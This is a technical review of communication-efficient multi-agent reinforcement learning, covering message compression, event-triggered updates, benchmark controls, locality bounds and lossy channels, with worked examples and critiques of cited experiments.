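| Navigation (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | – | 0.81 |

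CommFormer failed to learn Navigation. It did about as well as SLIM in two of the other tasks, and the 1.2-point difference in the medium junction is smaller than the variation between CommFormer's runs. With 20 agents in Navigation, SLIM earned 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02, though Canesse and colleagues only had enough computing time to test those two methods.

SLIM's performance fell little as the budget shrank, apart from a small drop in Traffic Junction at the tightest limits. CommFormer got much worse, and CommNet and IC3Net either did poorly at every budget or dropped sharply. A version of CommFormer with half its links did worse than the full version and varied more between runs. The full version couldn't be tested at β = 1 because it uses two rounds of communication per step, so each message would have had to be half a number long.

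These results fit the double penalty, but they don't separate its effect from other possible causes. TarMAC keeps its messages separate from its policy, yet it also lost performance in every task except Navigation. SLIM differs from TarMAC in other ways too, such as delivering messages within the same step. Testing a version of SLIM with a shared list would have isolated the penalty, but Canesse and colleagues removed only the cache. Without it, agents at β = 8 took 14.3 steps instead of 13.1 in the medium Predator-Prey task. The researchers also tuned SLIM on these tasks, but mostly used the published settings for the other designs.

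The experiment also lacks a comparison team that sends no messages. If SLIM does nearly as well with one number per message as with 64, one number may be enough, or the agents may hardly need the messages. Cars in Traffic Junction are blind, so they probably do need them. Finding out how small a message can get also requires measuring it in bits, because a single number can carry a lot of information. Stored in 32 bits, it can distinguish about 4 billion cases, while identifying a cell on a 20-by-20 grid takes only 9 bits.

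### Keeping only what the task needs

An agent can save bits by leaving out whatever its teammates can't use, since they only need enough information to act well. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this aim with that of classical communication theory, where the receiver should be able to reconstruct what the sender transmitted.

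The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues published in 2000, turns this aim into an objective. The sender observes S and sends M, and Y is what the receiver needs to predict, such as which action is best. The sender should choose its messages to minimise

I(S; M) − w I(M; Y)

I is mutual information in bits. The first term is the information the message carries about the observation, and the second is the information it carries about the best action. The weight w sets how many bits of the first term one bit of the second offsets.

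Suppose the scout at the two bridges also sees the weather, which is equally likely to be any of eight types and doesn't affect the crossing. The left bridge is open 80% of the time, so learning which bridge is open provides 0.72 bits of information on average, and learning the weather adds 3 bits.

| The scout reports | I(S; M) | I(M; Y) | Objective at w = 2 | Objective at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
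| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the bridge | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.36 |
| the bridge and the weather | 3.72 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 3.36 |

At w = 2, the scout does best to name the bridge and omit the weather. At w = 0.5, the penalty for sending information outweighs its benefit, so the scout does best to report nothing.

Designers can't calculate these terms exactly for complicated observations, so they train neural networks on bounds instead. For the first term, they penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sender's distribution of messages and a fixed distribution that ignores the observation. For the second, they train another network to predict Y from the message and reward accurate predictions.

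*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses the team's reward as Y, but a message can predict the reward without helping any agent increase it. For example, if the scout finds both bridges closed, a report of this perfectly predicts a reward of zero, but the partner can do nothing with it. The bottleneck would still favour this message, even though its value, measured as expected gain in team return, is zero.

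A bottleneck also ties messages to one task. If the team's next job depends on the weather, the scout has to learn a new code. In *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024) instead train a network to compress and reconstruct all the agents' observations, without using any reward. They prove that, if the value function changes smoothly with the state, a reconstruction error of size ε changes the estimated value by at most Kε, where K measures how steeply the value can change. In their tests, a team could reuse this network for a new task in the same environment, where it worked better than one trained for a different task. It doesn't save bandwidth, though, because each agent compresses the observations only after receiving them from its neighbours.

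### Replacing a message with an index

Vector quantisation saves bits in a more direct way. The sender and receiver store the same codebook, a numbered list of typical messages. The sender finds the entry closest to its message and transmits only that entry's number. Suppose the codebook has four entries, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the sender's network produces (0.9, 0.2). The second entry is closest, so the sender transmits "2", which takes two bits, and the receiver looks up (1, 0).

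Farooq and Iqbal use a codebook of 16 entries, each containing 64 numbers. A message only has to identify one entry, so it takes 4 bits, whereas sending the 64 numbers at 32 bits each would take 2,048. The codebook takes up about 4 kilobytes in each agent's memory.

Choosing the closest codebook entry is a discrete step, like a yes-or-no gate, so it blocks backpropagation. During training, Farooq and Iqbal use a straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back as if the sender had transmitted its original list. Each entry moves slowly towards the average of the lists that senders have recently assigned to it, and a term in the training loss pulls the senders' lists towards the entries.

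The trained agents used nearly all the entries, and particular entries were associated with particular events, such as finding a target or meeting an obstacle. The messages were 4 bits long but had an entropy of 3.1 bits, so they carried at most 3.1 bits of information on average. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that quantisation kept 88% of the information about the observation. If both figures are right, the original lists of 64 numbers held at most about 3.5 bits of that information, so they were longer than necessary.

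In the simulated search-and-rescue test, four agents look for three to five targets on a 20-by-20 grid with moving obstacles. Each agent sees a 5-by-5 area. A learned gate controls when agents send messages, and each message lowers the reward by 0.1. The table shows averages over eight training runs.

| Team | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Random sending, with the same codebook | 22.1% | 1,400 |
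| Fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Bottleneck alone, without a codebook | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Attention | 31.5% | 2,200 |
| Complete observations | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Gate, bottleneck and codebook | 38.8% | 800 |

The scheduled team used slightly more bits than the full system but succeeded much less often, so the timing of messages affects performance. Agents using the full system sent most of their messages when they found a target, met an obstacle or got in one another's way, and almost none during routine movement. A stricter gate reduced the total to 450 bits and the success rate to 32.1%. At 200 bits, success fell to 18.9%, not far above the silent team's rate.

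The main reported reduction of 71%, from 2,800 bits to 800, is less certain. If the team without a codebook had sent lists of 64 ordinary numbers, its 2,616 bits would have covered barely more than one message per episode. Farooq and Iqbal must have counted bits in some other way for the teams without a codebook, and the reduction depends on how they did it. They also trained their own system without a penalty for sending, which gives a cleaner comparison because both versions use 4-bit messages. The version without the penalty used 2,891 bits and succeeded 35.2% of the time.

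The higher success rate is also uncertain. The full system has 1.4 million parameters, while the team that shares complete observations has 1.2 million. When Farooq and Iqbal enlarged the second team's network to match, its success rate rose to 36.1%. They treat the remaining difference as confirmation, but the p-value they report, 0.048, is above their stated threshold of 0.01. A standard two-sided test using their averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.07. The evidence that the system needs fewer bits is therefore stronger than the evidence that it performs better than full communication.

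Farooq and Iqbal tested some of the factors that β leaves out. The team kept 85% of its performance when 20% of packets were lost, 78% when losses came in bursts, and between 85% and 92% with delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds. All these results come from one synthetic task.

### A penalty on informative messages

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, also build on the bottleneck, but their messages remain lists of ordinary numbers. For each number, a network outputs a mean μ and a spread s. During training, the agent draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread, so noise hides the finer details. The training penalises each message by

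½ Σ [(s² + μ²)/s₀² − 1 + log(s₀²/s²)]

The sum runs over the numbers in the message. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread s₀. This curve carries no information because it is the same whatever the agent has observed. If μ = 5 and s = 1, the penalty is 12.5 when s₀ is 1 and about 1,297 when s₀ is 0.1.

The network can get round the apparently tight limit of a small s₀ by scaling down both μ and s. With s₀ = 0.1, it can shrink μ to 0.5 and s to 0.1. The mean is still five times s, so the message is as informative as before, and the penalty is again 12.5. Duan and colleagues set a minimum for s, which restricts this scaling.

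They added the method to a design with a learned sparse graph and tested it on StarCraft battles, with five training runs per setting. The ratio r is message length divided by observation length.

| Map | Without the penalty, r = 0.30 | With the penalty, r = 0.10 | With the penalty, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 86.8% wins | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 78.8% | 78.3% | 84.1% |

The agents won slightly more often with messages a sixth as long. When both designs used r = 0.05, the version with the penalty won 5–10% more often on these maps. On a graph that connected every pair of agents, the penalty made no difference on one map and raised the win rate by 2% on the other. Duan and colleagues explain that the penalty helps more on a sparse graph because each link has to carry more of the information an agent needs. The benefit also depended on how the penalty was tuned. Across nine settings,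 the win rate on 8m_vs_9m ranged from 78.3% to 88.2%, a wider gap than the one in the table.

Here, however, making messages 83% shorter doesn't mean sending 83% fewer bits. According to the formulas in the appendix, the agents exchange information through two graph layers, and the penalty applies to the list that comes out of the second. An agent feeds that list into its own action values after it has heard from its neighbours. The first layer takes in a different list of the same length, an encoding of the agent's observation. On one of the test maps, an observation has 82 numbers, so each of these lists has about 4 numbers at r = 0.05 and 25 at r = 0.30. If the agents ran the layers themselves, each would send its encoded observation in the first round and 128 numbers in the second. Lowering r from 0.30 to 0.05 would then reduce the total by 14%, from 153 numbers to 132.

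At execution, the agents use the mean μ without noise. The noise and the penalty affect what the network learns to send, but they do not limit the number of bits in a message after training.

### Does the task need messages at all?

A team that doesn't need messages can compress them almost to nothing without harm. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much information agents need in the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge by training agents that received only the time step and their own identity number. These agents couldn't see enemies, teammates or their own health, so they could only play back a fixed sequence of actions.

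On several maps, including 3s5z, these blind agents won as often as agents with normal observations. On 8m_vs_9m they did clearly worse but still won many battles. They failed completely on only four maps. A fixed sequence works because every battle on a map starts with the same units in the same places and unfolds in much the same way.

Duan and colleagues also used 3s5z and 8m_vs_9m to compare short messages with ones six times as long. On 3s5z, agents can win without any information about the battle, so a high win rate doesn't show that a short message preserved what they needed to know. The messages may still have helped the agents learn faster. Duan and colleagues also tested their method on a map from the newer benchmark and a pursuit task, where it kept its advantage at r = 0.05, but they compared the two message lengths only on the older maps.

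Ellis and colleagues built that newer benchmark, SMACv2, with random units and starting positions, and blind agents can't learn a good policy on any of its maps. Even when agents need to observe their surroundings, they may not need to communicate. They need to communicate only if one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other can neither see nor infer, which the researchers call meaningful partial observability. In StarCraft, units see farther than they can shoot and start close together, so each usually sees the enemies it could attack.

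They therefore added a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. They also prevented units from using the game's list of possible attacks to work out that an unseen enemy was in range. With this fix, standard algorithms without messages came close to solving some maps when every agent could see the enemies in its range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it. Good communication could recover the difference in performance between those two conditions.

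Tessera and colleagues measured how much one agent's history helps predict a teammate's action, and the result was positive in 26 of their 37 scenarios. In the cooking game Overcooked, it was positive in 20% of layouts in the original version, where agents see everything, and in 82% in a second version that deliberately hides information. For StarCraft-style battles, the figure was 67% on both the old and the new maps, so the redesign may have added randomness without adding much need to share information.

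Estimates of this kind can be above zero by chance, so Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within an episode to destroy any real connection between agents. They counted a result only if it exceeded the average for the shuffled data.

### Messages or a larger network

A communication module adds parameters, so a team may improve because its networks are larger rather than because its agents exchange messages. In *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, Artaud and colleagues (2024) tested this by training agents with and without messages, using hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 units in the agents' main networks.

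In the StarCraft battle 3s_vs_5z, agents learned to win every time without communicating. Adding messages made almost no difference, so the communication network mostly added overhead. Agents with small networks struggled with or without messages, and those with larger networks learned much faster.

In the Predator-Prey task, four predators chase two moving prey, and the team loses points whenever a predator attacks alone. Silent teams never achieved a positive return, whatever the size of their networks. Teams that exchanged messages did, and larger networks improved their returns further. Messages therefore helped this learning algorithm. A silent team trained by another method might also succeed, because part of the difficulty is that agents punished for failed joint attacks learn not to attack.

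In some of these teams, each agent had its own networks, which creates a problem for training. A message affects only the receivers' decisions, so the sender's message network gets no gradient and never changes. Pina and colleagues solve this by having each agent read its own message as well. The sender then learns messages that help with its own decisions, and the receivers learn to use them.

### Controls for a fair comparison

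No single comparison can show that a sparse protocol works. A team might beat its rivals because it has a larger network, because its designers tuned it more carefully, or because messages hardly matter in the task. Each of the following controls rules out a different explanation.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A silent team, trained from scratch | Whether messages help at all |
| A silent team with as many parameters | Whether a larger network would have done as well |
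| A team that sees everyone's observations | How much communication could add |
| Random or scheduled sending with as many bits | Whether the choice of moment matters |
| Messages swapped between episodes | Whether receivers use the content |
| Equal tuning effort and several training runs | Whether the gain comes from tuning or luck |

The silent team has to train without messages. If a designer instead switches off the channel of a team trained with messages, the agents receive inputs they never saw in training, and their performance may drop sharply even if they could have learned the task without communicating.

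Swapping messages is a milder test. During execution, each receiver gets a message that the same sender sent at the same time step of another episode. The messages still look normal but no longer describe the current situation. If the return stays the same, the receivers either ignore the messages or use only something that doesn't vary between episodes, such as the sender's usual role. If the return falls, the receivers rely on the messages' content, but this doesn't prove that the task requires it. For example, agents in 3s5z might come to depend on messages in a battle they could have learned to win without them.

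The silent team and the team that sees everything mark a floor and a ceiling. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, include both when they test messages that agents learn without using the reward. One can then express a result as the share of the gap that a team closes:

(return − silent return) / (full-information return − silent return)

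When the gap is calculated from Farooq and Iqbal's success rates instead of returns, the team on a fixed schedule closes 59% of it and their full system closes 117%. A figure above 100% means that the team with complete observations did worse than a team with less information. Since the team with complete observations could have ignored the extra information, it has probably not learned to use what it has. In that case, the true gap is larger than the measured one and both percentages are too high.

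Designers comparing protocols also have to decide whether to hold the budget or the team's performance constant. Canesse and colleagues fix the budget and compare performance. *HiComm* (2026) compares how much information each receiver gets per episode when the teams perform equally well. This measure covers a whole episode, so silent steps lower it, but they don't lower β. Plotting performance against bits allows both comparisons and shows where a team starts to fail. The bit count should include requests, replies, headers and any data the agents exchange to choose their links, since a protocol can look sparse simply because its designers left these out.

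A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Wittner reviewed 29 papers and found no communication method that is best for every problem. Ellis and colleagues note that papers at the leading conferences most often use a single benchmark, and they recommend using several. For work on sparse communication, at least one benchmark should be a task that a well-trained team can't solve without communicating.

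## How rarely agents can exchange information while acting

Tests on trained teams can show which protocol did best on a task, but not whether the team could have managed with less communication. For some simple problems, researchers can prove how much a team loses when its members communicate less often, over shorter distances or with a delay.

### A threefold gain from better timing

In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) study a controller that keeps a randomly drifting quantity x near 0 by occasionally resetting it to exactly 0. They model the drift as a Wiener process, the continuous-time version of a random walk. If x starts at 0, its average squared value after time t is t, in suitable units. They compare two ways of timing the resets, both averaging one reset per h units of time.

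With a fixed schedule, the average squared error grows from 0 to h between resets, so its mean over time is

(1/h) ∫₀ʰ t dt = h/2

The alternative is event-triggered control, in which the controller acts only when x reaches d or −d. Two steps give the error:

1. On average, x² grows at the same rate as time, so x² − t has no tendency to rise or fall. At the moment of a reset x² equals d², so the average time between resets is also d². Setting d² = h gives both methods the same rate.
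2. Over a long run, the density of x is (d − |x|)/d², a triangle with its peak at 0. On each side of 0 it must be a straight line, because random drift would change any other shape. The mean squared error is then 2 ∫₀ᵈ x²(d − x)/d² dx = d²/6 = h/6.

The threshold therefore cuts the mean squared error to a third. The same calculation applies when x is the gap between a robot's position and its teammate's estimate of that position. Suppose the squared gap grows by 1 cm² per second on average. If the robot reports its position once a minute, the mean squared gap is 30 cm². If it instead reports whenever the gap reaches 7.7 cm, it sends as many messages, but the mean squared gap falls to 10 cm². A fixed schedule would need a report every 20 seconds to match that.

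Åström and Bernhardsson also report a gain of 4.7, but that figure compares threshold resets with a periodic controller that can't reset x instantly and instead applies a constant correction over the whole interval. Only the factor of 3 comes from timing alone. According to *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), later studies proved that a threshold on the deviation is the best timing rule for this process at a given average rate, if the receiver keeps using the last value it received.

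### What the gain depends on

The calculation assumes that the sender observes x continuously, that every message arrives instantly and that each reset is exact. It limits only the average message rate, so several messages may come in quick succession.

The factor of 3 changes if the drift isn't purely random. Thelander Andrén (2020), in *On LQG-Optimal Event-Based Sampling*, calculated the ratio for processes that tend to return to 0 or move away from it. If x returns to 0 by itself, the advantage disappears as resets become rare, because both methods then leave x alone most of the time. In an example where x moves away from 0, the ratio rises to about 4.15 and then settles near 3.54.

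The gain is also smaller when one message has to correct many quantities. Thelander Andrén proved that for n randomly drifting quantities, the ratio lies between 1 + 2/n and 3. It equals 1 + 2/n when all the quantities drift equally fast and matter equally, so it is 2 for two quantities and 1.2 for ten. With many independent quantities, the total squared error grows almost steadily, so it crosses the threshold at nearly regular times and the best rule is close to a fixed schedule.

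The advantage of communicating only when a threshold is crossed, rather than on a fixed schedule, doesn't necessarily extend to teams. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (2023) analyses drifting agents that try to agree on a common value. In that setting, a fixed schedule beats thresholds once the team is large enough.

### Learned timing in 2026

The exact results require a simple model of the drift, but for more complicated machines, a learned policy can choose when to update. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. A standard controller takes over if the machine is predicted to leave the safe range soon. On a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole and a simulated drone, the average interval between updates was 1.45 to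 3.51 times as long as with a classical trigger.

A standard controller that updated at the same average rate, but at fixed intervals, was unstable on all three machines. Haroon and colleagues conclude that adaptive timing makes rare updates safe, but they had designed that controller for continuous updates, while the learned policy could adapt its commands to long intervals. On the cart, the learned policy's average interval was 96% of the longest one allowed, so its timing can't have varied much. A controller designed for a fixed interval of that length would have been a fairer comparison. The experiments also controlled only one machine at a time, so they don't show what happens when several agents need the channel at once.

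Hashemi and Maity (2026), in *Multi-Agent Event-Triggered LQG Control under Shared Communication Constraints*, study agents that don't affect one another's movements but share a network with room for only C messages per step. They show that each agent can calculate its control rule as if it were alone, and only the decisions about when to send messages have to be made jointly. A central scheduler plans these decisions over the remaining steps, carries out the first one and then plans again.

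They also propose a faster method, in which each agent scores the benefit of sending now, and up to C agents with the highest positive scores send. In the simplest case, where only the current step matters, the score is the squared error minus a penalty for sending a message. With errors of 1, 2 and 4 and a penalty of 3, the scores are −2, 1 and 13. Only the third agent sends if C is 1, and the second also sends if C is 3, but the first does not because its score is negative. In simulations, this method performed nearly as well as the full scheduler with much less computation. But the scheduler must receive every agent's score at every step, and if an agent's state is a single number, its score is as long as the message it might save.

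Some learned triggers reduce something other than messages between agents. In *On Optimal Event-Triggered Distributed Control for Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a team of followers to track a leader, using a trigger that decides when a follower updates its own control signal. They prove that all errors stay within some bound and that the trigger can't fire infinitely often in a finite time. But the formula for the control signal uses the neighbours' current outputs, so the proof doesn't show that followers can communicate with each other less often.

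### Ignoring distant agents

In a large network, an agent may be able to ignore most of the others. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) consider networks in which each agent's next state depends only on its own action, its current state and the current states of its direct neighbours. Each agent has its own reward and chooses its actions based on its own state. Examples include traffic lights on connected roads and wireless users who share access points.

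Influence crosses one link per step in this model, so an agent k + 1 links away can't affect agent i's reward until k + 1 steps later. From then on, agent i's discounted rewards add up to at most γᵏ⁺¹ r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the largest reward per step. Changing anything more than k links away therefore changes agent i's expected return by at most

c ρᵏ⁺¹, with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ)

If each agent's behaviour quickly becomes independent of the network's initial state, the bound also holds with a ρ smaller than γ. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) gives the same bound for agents whose actions also depend on their neighbours' states.

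To bring the factor ρᵏ⁺¹ down to 1%, k + 1 must be at least 6.6 if ρ is 0.5 and 43.7 if ρ is 0.9. Agent i can then ignore everyone 7 or more links away in the first case and 44 or more in the second. When ρ = γ, c is the largest return an agent could possibly earn, so the error is at most 1% of that. How many agents remain depends on the shape of the network:

| Network | Agents within 6 links | Agents within 43 links |
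|---|---|---|
| Line | 13 | 87 |
| Square grid | 85 | 3,785 |
| Tree with three links per agent | 190 | 26 trillion |

At ρ = 0.9, an agent in a tree-like network can ignore almost no other agent. Even 13 agents can be too many for a table of values, because with two states and two actions each, they have 4¹³, or about 67 million, combinations of states and actions.

The bound covers errors in estimated values and in the gradients that agents use to improve their policies. It doesn't bound the return a team loses by using only local information, because the policies in this model are local from the start. Agents up to k links apart also exchange information only during training and need no messages afterwards. DeWeese and Qu's result on limited vision is more useful for designing a communication system because it bounds the loss in return.

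### Influence that does not fade

Discounting can make distant agents look less important than they are. Suppose 20 robots stand in a line, each in the state "go" or "stop". At every step, each robot after the first copies the previous state of the robot before it. The only reward is 10, which the last robot earns if it is in the state "go" after 19 steps. The starting state of the first robot, 19 links away, then determines the whole reward.

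With a discount factor of 0.9, this difference is 10 × 0.9¹⁹ = 1.35 when valued at the start. With a factor of 0.99 it is 8.3, and without discounting it is the full 10 however long the line is. The bound of Qu and colleagues holds in the discounted cases, but it shrinks with distance only because later rewards count for less. If the designer cares equally about early and late rewards, ignoring the first robot would be a serious mistake. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) covers teams that weigh rewards at all times equally. In that setting, the influence of distant agents does not automatically decay with distance, and the proof covers only a subclass of problems.

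### Matching neighbours with local messages

The shape of the network also matters when agents have to agree. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) studies agents that each choose −1 or +1 and want to match their direct neighbours. Before choosing, they can send messages to anyone up to r links away. The model treats the two actions symmetrically to rule out conventions agreed in advance, such as always choosing +1, which would let agents match perfectly without any messages.

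One solution is to divide the network into communities, each with a leader that picks an action at random and tells the members. Neighbours in the same community always match, and neighbours in different communities match half the time, so how often neighbours match overall depends on how many links run between communities.

- **Line:** a leader can reach r agents on each side, so a community has 2r + 1 members. With r = 10, one link in 21 crosses a border and 2.4% of neighbouring pairs mismatch.
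- **Square grid:** communities are squares with r + 1 agents on each side. With r = 10, one link in 11 crosses a border and 4.5% of pairs mismatch.
- **Endless tree with three links per agent:** a community of m agents has m + 2 links to the outside, however large it is. At least a third of all links cross a border, so at least 17% of pairs mismatch for any r.

On a line or a grid, agents can make mismatches as rare as they like by sending messages farther, but on the infinite tree they can't. Large random networks have the same problem because the network around almost every agent looks like such a tree. Finite trees don't have this problem because so many of their agents are near the ends of branches that the trees split easily into small groups.

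Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that agents cannot avoid this limit by using messages more cleverly. For any strategy, they calculate how much each nearby agent influences a given agent's choice. If two neighbours nearly always match, the same agents must influence both to nearly the same degree. Each agent can then pick a leader at random, favouring those who influence it most, and neighbours will usually pick the same one. A strategy with few mismatches could therefore be used to divide the agents into communities with few links between them, which is impossible on the tree.

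For the tree, the proof shows only that at least 0.7% of pairs must mismatch, while 17% mismatch with the leader method. The true minimum could be anywhere in between. The result applies to cooperative teams as well as selfish agents because the proof doesn't use the agents' incentives. It doesn't apply to teams that can agree on a convention or a shared random number beforehand, as most engineered teams can.

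### Sharing everything with a delay

Agents that immediately share everything act as a single decision-maker, but when agents share nothing, finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) studies cases in between, such as agents that share their observations and actions one step late. It proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal joint policy in quasi-polynomial time, which is roughly n to the power log n for a problem of size n. If n is 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which is still impractical but far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰¹ steps of an exponential-time algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps.

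Delayed sharing helps because it limits how much each agent knows that the others don't. In the doorway problem, suppose each robot learns its teammate's position and move one step late. Each robot then knows where the other was and which way it tried to go, and is unsure only whether that move succeeded. A plan for one robot's next move has to cover two possible positions, so there are 4² = 16 possible plans. Without sharing, a plan may have to cover all 21 positions, which gives about 4 trillion. Longer delays quickly undo this advantage. With a three-step delay, a robot can have had 2³ = 8 different sequences of successes and failures, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 plans, and with a five-step delay there are about 10¹⁹.

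Short delays alone aren't enough, because the history that the agents have in common keeps growing. The condition that carries the proof is observability, which requires the agents' combined observations to reveal enough about the state. For any two beliefs b and b′ about the state,

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ κ ‖b − b′‖₁

O contains the probability of each joint observation in each state, and κ is a positive constant. The condition requires the observation probabilities under any two beliefs to differ by at least κ times as much as the beliefs themselves. For a hidden state with two values and a sensor that is right 80% of the time, κ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the sensor is right half the time, κ is 0 and the condition fails.

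When κ is positive, new observations keep correcting the agents' beliefs, so the effect of an old mistake fades exponentially. The agents therefore lose little by remembering only the recent part of their common history. The length they need to remember grows only logarithmically with the problem's size and the required accuracy, which keeps the number of cases quasi-polynomial.

Planning can be intractable when agents can't share their observations, even if those observations together determine the state exactly. Dec-MDPs, such as the doorway problem, have this property, so κ is 1, yet solving a general Dec-MDP without messages is NEXP-complete.

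The result also requires that what agents can infer from their common history not depend on the policies they have been following. A one-step delay in sharing information guarantees this. If agents instead share everything periodically, an agent's guess about its teammate between exchanges generally depends on the teammate's policy, so the result needs extra structure, such as actions that don't affect the state. Finding the best policy for a team, rather than just an equilibrium, also requires each one-step choice to be tractable. This holds, for example, when only one agent at a time controls how the state changes.

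### When silence may mean failure

The guarantees so far assume that messages arrive. Suppose instead that the robot reporting its drifting position loses a fraction q of its reports without knowing it. Each report gives the robot's current position, so the next one to arrive fully corrects the teammate's estimate. Until then, each missing report adds h to the expected squared gap. At a random moment, the teammate has missed an average of q/(1 − q) reports in a row, so the mean squared gap rises by hq/(1 − q) under either timing rule.

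| Reports lost | Fixed schedule | Threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50h | 0.17h | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.61h | 0.28h | 2.2 |
| 20% | 0.75h | 0.42h | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.50h | 1.17h | 1.3 |

Delays have a similar effect. If every report arrives D units of time late, both gaps grow by D. A delay of half the average interval cuts their ratio from 3 to 1.5.

With a perfect channel and a threshold rule, a teammate that hears nothing knows that the gap is smaller than d, but if reports can be lost, the gap could be any size. Sending reports regularly even when nothing has changed, as with the time limit in temporal message control, lets the teammate notice a broken link. If the robot learns at once that a report has failed, it can resend the report, and the ratio returns to 3 as long as both timing rules allow repeats. *Sampling for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over an Unreliable Channel*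 (2023) analyses the same kind of drift for a sender that waits for each delivery before taking the next sample.

On a shared channel, threshold rules can cause messages to be lost, because agents don't know when others will transmit. If many agents transmit at random times in a channel divided into slots, at most about 37% of the slots carry exactly one message, while a fixed schedule can use every slot. A threshold rule that needs a third as many successful messages as a fixed schedule would therefore still need about 90% as many slots. For this reason, *On time-triggered and event-based control of integrator systems* analyses the control rule together with the channel.

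Losses affect the other guarantees in different ways:

- **Distant agents:** the bound on influence still holds during execution, because the agents in that model don't need messages to act. If agents do relay information and each link loses 10% of messages, 48% of messages survive 7 links and only 1% survive 44.
- **Leaders:** an agent that misses its leader's message chooses at random. If 10% of these messages go missing, about 9.5% of pairs within a community mismatch. On the line with r = 10, this is about four times the mismatch that the borders cause, so sending messages further would help little.
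- **Delayed sharing:** the proof needs a history that all agents know they have in common. After a loss, the sender may believe that a teammate has information it never received, and an acknowledgement can go missing too. Repeating each message three times reduces a 10% loss rate to 0.1% if losses are independent, but the agents must then plan for a longer delay.

Agents can also learn to adapt to a poor channel. In *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels*, Weil, Ekinci and colleagues (2023) let each agent choose the size of its message at every step, with size zero meaning silence. Longer messages take up more slots and are more likely to collide. In a channel with eight slots, for instance, two four-slot messages overlap half the time, while two one-slot messages overlap one time in eight. The agents learn the value of each size from the returns their teammates collect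 afterwards, so they have a reason to keep the channel clear for others. This worked better than fixed message sizes in a task where agents had to predict digits from partial information, but Weil and colleagues report that the method had limitations in Traffic Junction.

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, compress messages with the discrete cosine transform, a signal-processing technique, and discard some of the detail. They train the messages to help predict each agent's next observation, and report that the team still performs well under heavy compression. But a compressed message arrives on every step, so these results don't show how the team would perform when no message arrives.

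Packet losses hurt Farooq and Iqbal's search-and-rescue team more when they came in bursts than when they were scattered. In a burst, an agent misses several updates in a row, and repeating a message immediately doesn't help if the channel is still down.

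## How many communication rounds learning needs

A robot must report its position in time for its teammate to react. Experience shared for learning is less urgent, so agents can store it and pool it in occasional communication rounds. But if the rounds are too rare, each agent wastes time learning what another already knows.

Researchers measure learning mainly by regret and sample complexity. Regret is the reward that agents lose while they learn. It is the difference between the expected returns of the best policy and the policy the agents used, summed over all episodes. If the best policy earns 10 per episode and the agents average 8 over 100 episodes, their regret is 200. Sample complexity is the number of observations an agent needs to bring its error below a chosen ε. A team of M agents has a linear speed-up if each member needs only 1/M as many observations as an agent that learns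 alone.

The number of rounds depends heavily on whether the agents learn separate copies of one task or learn to act together.

### Copies of one task

*Communication Efficient Parallel Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Ganguly and Aggarwal, 2021) studies agents that each have their own identical environment, such as self-driving cars that are far apart. No agent's actions affect another's results, so an observation is equally useful to all of them.

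If M such agents never communicate, each agent's regret grows with the square root of T, the number of steps, so their total regret is proportional to M√T. If they share everything, they learn like one agent that takes MT steps, and their total regret is proportional to √(MT). With 100 agents, sharing everything cuts total regret to a tenth.

Agents can get nearly all of this benefit without sharing every observation immediately. The typical error of an average over n observations is proportional to 1/√n, so doubling the number of observations reduces the error by only 29%. If agents wait for a visit count to double before they synchronise, their estimates are never much worse than if they had shared everything immediately. Twenty doublings take a count from one to about a million, and 20 more take it to about a trillion, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number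 of visits.

But each state-action pair has its own count. A robot that can make four moves in each of 21 cells has 84 pairs, which could require 84 × 20 = 1,680 rounds if no two counts double at the same time. The agents also don't know the team's total between rounds, because each sees only its own visits.

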